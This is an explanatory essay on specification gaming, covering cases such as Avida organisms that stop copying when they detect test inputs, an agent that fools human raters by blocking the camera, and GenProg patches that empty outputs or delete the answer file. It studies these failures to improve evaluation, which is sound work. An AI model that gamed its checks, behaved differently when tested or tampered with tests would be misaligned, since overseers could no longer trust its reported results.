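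The third case comes from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Winning is too rare to serve as a reward, so agents commonly trained on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

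Camping on an early level can score higher than going deeper because an agent stops earning points when it dies. In a hypothetical example, an agent on an early level earns 1 point per turn and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each turn, so it can expect about 10,000 points in its lifetime. On a deeper level, it earns 5 points per turn but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each turn, so it can expect only about 5,000.

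The NetHack case is less clear-cut than the other two. The boat could presumably have finished the course, and the StarCraft agents passed up kills that were available to them. But a NetHack agent that would die soon after going downstairs had little chance of reaching the amulet anyway, so it stayed near the entrance partly because it was weak. Researchers could test how much the score contributed to this behaviour by checking whether an agent that can survive deeper down still stays near the entrance.

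### Exploit or valid answer?

The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows came out of a project on recovering from damage. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a robot with a broken leg or motor to find a new way of walking within two minutes. To prepare, they built a large collection of gaits in simulation. Their algorithm described each gait by six numbers, the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for every combination. The team expected to find no gait for the combination of six zeros, but the algorithm found one in which the robot walked on its elbows with its feet off the ground.

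In Lehman and colleagues' account, the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second because the team cared about the steady gait, not how the robot got into it. The robot could therefore use its feet while turning over and still count as never touching the ground with them. The rule allowed an unexpected solution, whereas Sims had disregarded the start of a trial to exclude an unwanted one.

The humanoid that slid on its hips came from an experiment with a similar description of gaits. In this task, a trial usually ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because thrashing after a fall doesn't obscure the value of the good steps before it. The researchers deliberately removed the limit to see what their algorithm would find. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso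 and hands up, and each foot touched the ground close to 0% of the time. The height limit had also been preventing this kind of movement.

Lehman and colleagues accept the elbow-walker as legitimate, but Dharna and colleagues call both gaits exploits. What happens when somebody tries to use a result is a more useful test than whether it is surprising or follows the written rule, since every case in this section followed the rule. Sims's falling rod fails in a longer trial. Over twenty seconds it still moves only *h*/2, so its average speed halves, while a crawler's stays about the same. No workshop would make the 20-metre lens, and the boat never finishes its race. All three are exploits on any reasonable view of what the experimenters wanted.

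The elbow-walker does better. It keeps moving throughout the trial, and a robot with damaged feet might well need a gait that doesn't use them. If the real robot can turn itself over and its elbows can take the load, the gait should work outside the simulator, which would make it a valid and useful answer.

For the humanoid, the result of the test depends on the purpose. Sliding on its hips would be useless in a robot meant to carry a tray across a room, but the researchers were asking which gaits were possible without the height limit, and this was one of them. Anyone who wants upright walking can put the limit back.

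## Faults in simulated physics and game engines

Unlike Karl Sims's falling towers, which obeyed the laws of physics, some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. Swimming speed was a sensible score, but the simulated world was faulty and supplied energy that the creatures' muscles had not produced.

### Energy from the time step

A physics simulator can't follow motion continuously. It stores the position and velocity of every body, calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a short interval called the time step, and repeats. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first did this with the simple Euler method. If a body has position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, and the time step is *dt*, the usual (explicit) form of the method sets the new position and velocity to

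*x′ = x + v·dt*

*v′ = v + a·dt*

Both lines use the velocity and acceleration from the start of the step, as if they stayed constant until its end. This is nearly true for a body that glides or falls. When a body swings back and forth, the force on it keeps changing, and the method adds energy.

Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Its acceleration is −*w*²*x*, where *w* is the frequency of the swing in radians per second (one full swing is about 6.3 radians). Its energy, leaving out a constant factor, is *E = v² + w²x²*, and in reality this never changes. After one Euler step it is

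*E′ = (v − w²x·dt)² + w²(x + v·dt)²*

Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms in *xv* that cancel, and the rest simplifies to

*E′ = (1 + w²·dt²) · E*

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by a number greater than one, wherever the weight is in its swing. After one simulated second, the energy has grown by these factors:

| Frequency *w* | Full swings per second | Growth with *dt* = 0.01 s | Growth with *dt* = 0.001 s |
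|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 2.8 million | 4.9 |

Lehman and colleagues note that the method worked well for typical motion. A fast twitch gains far more than slow paddling, which gains almost nothing. Small body parts help because a weight a quarter as heavy swings twice as fast on the same spring. With a step of 0.01 seconds, doubling the speed this way can raise the gain from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 50.

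Unlike a frictionless spring, a swimmer is driven by its muscles and slowed by the water, so the table shows only which movements gain energy, not how much the creatures gained. The simulated water could also have added energy. Drag should slow a paddle and never reverse it, but the Euler method calculates drag at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step. If that drag is 2.5 times what is needed to stop the paddle, the paddle ends the step moving backwards at 1.5 times its original speed. This error also favours small parts, which have a lot of surface for their weight.

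The simulator in Sims's 1994 papers had replaced the Euler method with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces at several points within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. For the spring with *w* = 20 and a step of 0.01 seconds, a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method loses about 0.009% of the energy in a second, while the Euler method multiplies the energy by 50. With the new method, Sims evolved creatures that swam with paddles, flippers and snake-like bodies.

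A shorter time step also reduces the error, but it makes runs slower. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. With a step of 0.05 seconds, a run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours. A step one tenth as long would have extended that to roughly two or three days.

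Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures evolved movements too violent for the physics engine to handle at the time step they used. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Because the score rewarded distance, this could raise a creature's score, so Taylor and Massey had to stop any trial in which the engine issued too many warnings or the parts moved too fast.

Checks like these catch explosions, but they would miss a swimmer that gets a tenth of its speed from a milder form of the same error. Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in other engines too and thought evolution would almost inevitably run into them. Sims had given a similar warning in 1994, which included rounding errors.

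### Energy from contact

A simulator can also create false energy when two bodies touch. Many simulators use a *penalty force* to keep a body from passing through the floor. Once the program detects the body below floor level, it pushes the body up like a spring, with more force the deeper the body has sunk.

The program checks for contact only once per step. A body that was just above the floor at one check, moving down at speed *v*, can be *v·dt* below it at the next, and nothing has slowed it on the way. A real spring would have taken energy from the body while the body compressed it. The simulated spring appears already compressed, and as it pushes the body out it can hand over as much as

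*½k(v·dt)²*

where *k* is its stiffness. Dividing this by the body's kinetic energy, *½mv²*, gives *k·dt²/m*. For a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, *k/m* equals *w*², so the largest free gain is a fraction *w²·dt²* of the body's energy, the same expression as in the Euler calculation. Here the body can collect it at every bounce, even if the simulator calculates free motion perfectly.

Suppose a one-kilogram body moving at one metre per second hits a floor with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, it sinks at most a millimetre before the simulator detects the contact, and gains at most 0.1% in energy. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, it can sink a centimetre and gain 10%. Ten such 10% gains would multiply its energy by 2.6.

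In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots that could have exploited this kind of error. The robots were made of small cubes, or voxels, usually on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Some voxels swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. The basic score was how far the robot's centre of mass moved in ten cycles. Each run tested 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations, and each experiment had 35 runs, so an experiment simulated about a million robots.

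Lehman and colleagues describe the exploit. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the longest safe time step from the number of voxels in the robot, giving larger robots shorter steps because it treated them as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few voxels, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest voxels sank into the ground between checks, the engine pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. By the formula above, tripling the time step allows nine times as much free energy per contact at the same speed.

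The researchers made three changes:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removes energy from each bounce.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step so that robots sank less far into the ground.

Lehman and colleagues report that these changes made the results more realistic, but they don't say how much each one contributed. The second change only stops robots from getting a long step by being tiny, while the third addresses the long step directly.

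*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014) describes the simulator but gives a different rule for the time step from the one that was exploited. The limit depends on the highest natural frequency of any connection between voxels, which comes from a stiff connection to a light voxel. Removing voxels would lengthen the step only if it removed those connections. The exploited rule may have belonged to another version of the program.

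The published version also had a soft floor. A very stiff floor would have required very short time steps, so Hiller and Lipson gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever voxel was touching it. They accepted that this allowed "significant floor penetration in some cases" because the robots' general behaviour still looked right.

The researchers had good reason to trust other parts of the simulator. It predicted that the tip of a thin beam would bend by 0.822 millimetres under a small load, against 0.823 from the exact formula. But all their numerical accuracy checks used beams clamped at one end, so none tested contact with a floor. Evolution selects for any behaviour that scores well, even if it depends on an unchecked part of the simulator.

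Vibration isn't always a sign of an exploit. Cheney and colleagues list a gait they call the Jitter among the ordinary gaits in their results. In it, the robot bounces its back section up and down to push itself forward. Someone watching a video might not be able to tell this gait from one powered by energy that simulation errors add. Rerunning the simulation with half the time step would help tell them apart, since a robot powered by its simulated muscles should travel about as far as before.

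Lehman and colleagues report that an error in the collision code threw one of Sims's jumpers into the air when the corners of two of its body parts touched in a certain way. When two parts of a real body push each other apart, they can't lift the whole body unless one of them also pushes against the ground, and even then the muscles have to supply the energy. A program that compared the creature's gain in energy with the work its muscles had done could have flagged the jump without anyone watching it.

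### Numbers the programmer didn't expect

Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space. One byte can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and in many programs adding 1 to 255 gives 0, as a car's odometer rolls over after its highest reading. Suppose a program calculates braking force as mass times deceleration and stores the result in one byte. An aircraft with a mass of 16 units that slows at a rate of 15 experiences a force of 240. If it slows at a rate of 16, the force is 256, but the program stores 0 and so records the harder braking as no force at all.

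In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but gently. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs created forces so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes recorded a force of zero. Because the score penalized stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, a landing that would have destroyed all three received a perfect score when the recorded force was zero.

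The one-byte example may explain why this happened so quickly. If the true forces are spread evenly over several thousand units, about a tenth of the stored values fall below 26, so a random program that brakes far too hard has a decent chance of appearing gentle without any gradual improvement.

Running more tests in the same simulator doesn't help expose exploits of its faults. Feldt (1998) evolved 80 controllers for an aircraft arrestment system and ran each on 10,000 test cases. He wanted to know whether evolution could produce versions of a program that fail on different occasions, so that a system combining them could tolerate a failure in any one. An overflow in the simulator would undermine this plan, because all 80 controllers could share the exploit and pass all 10,000 tests. The experience with the aircraft brake also led to work that deliberately used evolution to find software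 bugs.

A formula can fail outside its intended range even if the computer calculates it correctly. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow "buckyball" molecule. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, but the search produced an arrangement outside the model's intended range, with all the atoms at the same point.

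Lehman and colleagues don't give the formula, but a classic one for the energy of two atoms, the Buckingham potential, has the same flaw. At distance *r* the energy is

*A·e^(−B·r) − C/r⁶*

with positive constants *A*, *B* and *C*. At ordinary distances the first term keeps the atoms apart. As *r* shrinks to zero, the first term never exceeds *A*, while the second falls without limit, so two atoms in the same place have infinitely low energy. A physicist who starts with atoms at sensible distances may never notice, because an energy barrier stops them from getting that close. An evolutionary algorithm that places atoms at random can start on the wrong side of the barrier.

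The physicists changed their model so that atoms could no longer overlap. The next run again produced excellent energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They had tested the model on arrangements physicists study, a tiny fraction of those the algorithm could propose.

### Game engines

In *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO), a video game released in 2005, players train robots that evolve while the game is running. Players put walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots then learned to go around the walls.

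Exploits can also turn up in a finished game that people have played for decades. A team at the University of Freiburg trained neural networks to play the Atari game Q*bert with evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms that is itself decades old. In Q*bert the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. The team's program exploited two bugs:

- It lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but took no life away, so the program could do this again and again until the limit of 100,000 frames. Other people already knew about this bug.
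- It completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on to the second. The platforms blinked and points poured in while the program hopped about almost aimlessly. Even the game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know of this bug.

The second bug raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter returns to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times.

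Researchers use Atari games to compare how well algorithms learn to play, and a Q*bert score of a million from one bug is little evidence of that. An algorithm that reached 30,000 by clearing level after level would have learned more of the game. A player who only wants points could still reasonably use the bug, since Q*bert doesn't represent any outside world and one could argue that whatever its code allows is part of the game.

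OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulated world several times. Bowen Baker and his colleagues trained two teams in a playground built in the physics engine MuJoCo, with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Dharna and colleagues report that the playground at first had no edges. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. Baker's team enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

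The two teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves into rooms with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the hiders locked the ramps, and the seekers responded by "box surfing". They moved a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box to the hiders' shelter.

A person standing on a box can't move it forward without pushing backwards against something else. The simulated agents could, because they moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were on the ground. This made no visible difference while they were walking on the floor.

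The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Like the soft robots' floor, the wall let objects through under conditions its designers hadn't planned for.

Competition probably made these discoveries more likely. Without competition, a strategy that scores well can remain the best for a long time. In hide-and-seek, each team's improvement lowers the other's reward, so both kept trying new ways of using the same objects. The unintended strategies also resembled the intended ones. Blocking a door with a box and pushing a ramp through a wall both keep the seekers out, and recognizing the second as a fault requires knowing how walls should behave.

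The StarCraft agents that farmed regenerating shields also exploited the link between the game and the training software. In early experiments without rewards for damage, they learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. Once they crossed its edge, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over their units, and it was fairly good at winning battles. Jakob Foerster and his colleagues had seen rewards rise and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The researchers changed what happened at the boundary.

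### Simulators learned from data

The simulators described so far used hand-written rules. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings of an environment to predict what will happen next. It can then replace the environment during training, which is useful when the real one is slow or expensive to run.

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a neural-network model of a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted the next list from the current one, the player's action and its own memory of earlier steps. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a very small controller entirely inside this model.

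The controller got high scores, but some early versions did so by moving in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. Dharna and colleagues recount that even when a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that the fireball faded away. These movements have no such effect in the real game, so a controller that depends on them fails there.

Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that the controller had access to the second network's internal memory, whereas a human player sees only the screen. The controller's actions also fed into that network, so the controller could influence the memory as well as read it. Evolution therefore only had to find a pattern of movement that pushed the memory into a state from which the network predicted no fireballs. The network had learned from recordings of random play, so it had few or no examples to correct its predictions in such unusual states.

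A programmer can fix a bug like the one in NERO by finding and correcting the faulty code. A learned model has no single faulty line to correct, and it can be wrong wherever its recordings are sparse. Researchers can record the controller's new behaviour in the real game and retrain the model on it, which should remove that particular exploit. But the next controller may reach other situations that the recordings don't cover.

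Dharna and colleagues write that researchers increasingly train agents in learned environments. Their example is from 2018, and newer models predict far more accurately, so it can't show how often agents exploit current ones. Better average accuracy wouldn't rule out exploits, because a search for high scores favours the places where the model's errors inflate the score most. Added noise can make some exploits unreliable, and trials in the real environment can expose them, but each trial uses up some of the time or money the model was supposed to save.

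## Exploits of instruments, test conditions and physical surroundings

Testing candidates on real hardware rules out simulator faults, but each trial still happens in one place, at one temperature, for a limited time and with particular instruments. Selection depends only on how candidates score under the conditions that occur during the trials, so a candidate can come to rely on any of those conditions, including ones that nobody thought of as part of the test.

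### A circuit that relied on its own chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. The circuit's task, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), was to tell two tones apart. It received a square wave, a signal that jumps between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

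Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any outside components that could time the wave. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 0.1 milliseconds to repeat, at least 20,000 times as long.

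A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. For each of the 50 circuits in a generation, a computer loaded its string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, and the score was the difference between the average readings for the two frequencies. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations take about two weeks of testing, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

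Thompson had to correct a flaw in the integrator before evolution could make progress. A circuit that simply passed its input to its output should have scored zero, since a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But his correction factors imply that the integrator read about 0.7% higher for the 1 kHz tone, which was enough for the search to get stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson scaled the two readings so that such a circuit scored zero.

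By generation 220, the best circuit was essentially copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it gave the right output apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one at a time, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them, whose result went to no other cell, badly degraded the circuit's performance. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had built the cells for digital logic, but the score rewarded any electrical behaviour that separated the tones.

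The circuit's timing depended entirely on the physical properties of its parts, which change with temperature. The chip's case had been at 31.2 °C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, and heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb. In both cases, the output for one of the tones jumped to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time.

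To check whether the circuit depended on the specific silicon it evolved on, Thompson moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson expected problems on other chips too, since no two have exactly the same delays, but he reported no test on a second chip in the paper.

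According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Thompson's measurements show a more gradual loss of performance, at least when the temperature changed or the circuit was moved to another part of the same chip.

Lehman and colleagues class the circuit as a valid solution, which seems right, because Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do if it was free to use the physics of the silicon, and the circuit did tell the tones apart. It also handled frequencies that hadn't been used during its evolution, giving a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. But for an engineer who wanted to load the same design onto thousands of chips, it would have failed to generalise. For that purpose the test was too narrow, because it covered a range of temperatures but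 only one patch of silicon. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he wasn't certain this would succeed.

### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input signal. He connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and let evolution set the switches. He left out capacitors, which oscillators usually rely on for timing.

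A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. In early experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and evolution had nothing to start from. He therefore added a reward for any output at all, even noise. The final score for a circuit with a measured frequency above 60 Hz was

*a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)*

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly 25 kHz. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. A circuit at 60 Hz or below scored only *a*, because Layzell didn't want to reward circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

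Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone held a hand near them.

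An amplifier could get all three parts of the score. Amplifying its output raised *a*, and picking up a radio signal gave it the rest, provided the signal was near the right frequency and looked steady during the measurement. The equipment took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, so the measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds. If the readings in that time range from 24 to 26 kHz, with an average of 25, the ratio is 24/26 and the circuit gets 92% of the maximum for frequency. If the signal wanders between 10 and 40 kHz over a full second, with the same average, a one-second measurement would give it only 25%.

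Unlike Thompson's circuit, the radio is an exploit, because an oscillator has to generate its own signal and this one presumably depended on a nearby computer. Measuring for longer would have lowered its score, as would requiring a signal of 100 millivolts. Applying the voltage requirement from the start would have removed the reward for weak signals that got evolution going, but Layzell could have used that requirement as a final check.

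Even the successful oscillators depended on their exact components and surroundings. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite filters on the power supply. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground.

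This could not have happened in an ordinary circuit simulator, which includes soldering irons and radio waves only if somebody programs them in. Bird and Layzell saw this as an advantage, since evolution had built a sensor that nobody had specified. But for an experimenter who just wants an oscillator, physical testing avoids the simulator's faults while letting evolution exploit anything in the room that affects the circuit.

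### Playing dead in Avida

Test conditions can also differ from those of normal use, and candidates can evolve to behave differently in the two. The best-known case comes from Avida, a system of self-copying programs. Programs that perform certain tasks on their input numbers run faster, and so copy themselves faster.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how its digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can benefit from copying themselves faster or from being less easily damaged by mutations. He wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to stop copying speeds from improving. Lehman and colleagues recount that the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

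Copying speeds stayed level at first, but then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and went back to copying quickly in the main population. In an earlier account, in Discover (2005), the organisms instead stopped processing numbers when they received the test inputs, which would also have made them look slow.

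Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. Organisms could no longer distinguish the test from the main environment, but copying speeds still improved, because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, an organism that does a task half the time has a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, in which case it looks no faster than its parent and survives.

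The loss of half the mutants sounds like a heavy price, but a lineage pays it only once if its later copies are exact, since Ofria tested only new mutants. Suppose that the task doubles an organism's copying speed, so that doing it half the time makes the organism 1.5 times as fast on average. Ignore limits on space, and let ordinary organisms double in number every generation. After *t* of these generations, the descendants of the faster mutants, relative to those of an equal number of ordinary organisms, number

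*½ · 2^(1.5t) / 2^t = ½ · 2^(0.5t)*

They draw level after two generations and are 16 times as numerous after ten.

Testing each mutant ten times would catch most of these organisms, since only one in 1,024 would skip the task every time. But an organism that does the task 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of passing all ten tests. Small improvements could therefore get through and add up over many mutations.

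Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The check ran in the main population, so organisms that slowed down to pass it also copied themselves more slowly there. Comparing organisms with all their ancestors, not just their parents, also makes it harder for small gains in speed to accumulate.

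This happened during research that Claus Wilke, Ofria and others published in 2001. According to Caltech, the published work was about "survival of the flattest", the idea that an organism can copy itself more slowly and still win if mutations harm it less. The abstract reports competitions at different mutation rates but doesn't mention the test environment, so the details come from Ofria's later accounts.

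Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, compares the case to a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system with harmful goals realizes that it should behave well during testing so that people will release it. Muehlhauser defines a treacherous turn more broadly, as one in which a system learns to detect when someone is testing it and hides its unwanted properties until the test is over.

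The first Avida exploit fits Muehlhauser's definition but involves none of the reasoning in Bostrom's scenario. The organisms were short programs with no intentions and no awareness of the test or of Ofria, although Ofria describes them in *Discover* as deciding to "play dead". The exploit required only a difference between the two environments that could affect an organism's behaviour, and mutations that changed how it responded. Ofria's test then deleted the mutants that were fast in both environments and kept those that were fast only in the main population.

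In the second exploit, the organisms behaved the same way in both environments, but the test was too short to reveal how they behaved on average. Making a test indistinguishable from normal conditions therefore prevents the first exploit but not the second.

### Predictable tests and a single camera

The order of a test's questions can also reveal the answers. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that had to learn which foods were safe to eat. A network saw one item at a time and either ate it or ignored it. It received a reward signal for eating food and a punishment signal for eating poison. The researchers changed which items were poisonous from one lifetime to the next, so the networks couldn't evolve to have the answers built in.

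In an early version, according to Lehman and colleagues, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they saw. The items always alternated between food and poison, so a network could do well by reacting only to its last reward. One rule that works is to skip an item if the previous one brought a reward, and otherwise eat it. After eating food, the network skips the poison that follows. Skipping brings no reward, so it eats the next item, which is food. If a sequence starts with poison, the network makes one mistake and then gets everything right.

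If each item is equally likely to be food or poison, regardless of what came before, this rule is right only half the time. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order. In the published experiment, each network saw a season's four items in a random order every day.

Human judges can also miss exploits. In 2017 Paul Christiano and his colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents without a written score. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the agent came closer to the goal, and the system learned a reward from these choices. In one task a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

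A single camera image doesn't record depth directly. If the object is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand is 10 centimetres in front of it on the same line of sight, the hand covers the object as it might in a real grasp, and looks only about 11% larger than it would at the object's distance. A person watching a short clip could easily miss that difference. Hand positions that won more comparisons led to more reward, so the agent didn't need to know that there was a camera or a person.

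The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera at a different angle could also have shown the gap between the hand and the object. Asking more people to compare the original clips would probably have helped much less, since they would all have seen the same view. Automatic instruments can have similar blind spots. For example, a benchmark for graphics-processor code can stop its clock before the work is finished.

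## Programs evolved to pass test suites

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. Mutation changes a program's code, and the evaluator scores the result by running it. A running program can delete files, use up memory or shut down other programs, so it has more ways to affect its score than a list of leg movements does.

The best-documented exploits of this kind come from GenProg, a system that repairs buggy software. Programmers usually check their code with a *test suite*, a set of inputs with rules for judging the outputs. GenProg edits a faulty program until the program passes every test.

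### How GenProg finds a patch

GenProg starts with a faulty program, at least one test that the program fails because of the bug, and several tests that it passes. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever.

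GenProg first records which statements run during each test. It concentrates its changes on statements that run only in the failing test, and typically gives statements that also run in a passing test a hundredth of the weight. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts another after it, or swaps it with another, with equal probability. GenProg copies the statements it inserts from elsewhere in the same program rather than writing new ones. This relies on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another.

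GenProg's fitness function is a weighted count of the tests passed, and a candidate that doesn't compile scores zero. The search stops at the first candidate that passes every test, so an exploit only has to appear once and doesn't need to spread through the population. GenProg then strips out any changes that weren't needed to pass the tests.

One candidate patch for the divisor program just prints the second number and exits. It passes the failing test, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21, so adding that one test is enough to reject it. The correct patch copies the program's exit command to the line after it prints 55. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar bug in *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*. It sent Microsoft's Zune 30 music player into an infinite loop on the last day of a leap year.

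### A test that an empty list passes

In the keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) described how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's patch made the program always output nothing.

A test with this flaw takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def passes(output):
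    return all(output[i] <= output[i + 1]
               for i in range(len(output) - 1))
```

The function compares each item in the program's output with the next. If the input is 3, 1, 2, 2 and the program returns 1, 3, 2, 2, the second comparison fails, so the program fails. If the program returns an empty list, there are no items to compare, and Python's `all` returns true when it has nothing to check, so the program passes.

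An obvious fix is to require the output to be as long as the input, but a program could then return a row of zeros. Requiring the same set of values still lets it repeat the wrong one:

| Output for input 3, 1, 2, 2 | In order | Same length | Same set of values | Each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
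| 1, 2, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items in some order. For every value *v*,

*count(v, output) = count(v, input)*

Together with the original condition, this allows exactly one output for any list of numbers. The test must also keep its own copy of the input, because many sorting programs rearrange a list in place. Without that copy, a candidate that emptied the list would pass, since the test would be comparing two empty lists.

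GenProg had done the same thing in an early repair of nullhttpd, a small web server. The server had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. None of the five tests the server already passed made an ordinary POST request, so GenProg removed POST support. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

### Candidates that interfere with their own tests

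Some of GenProg's candidates changed the test conditions. In one project, the evaluator compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. According to Weimer's slides, the resulting patch deleted the answer file and produced no output.

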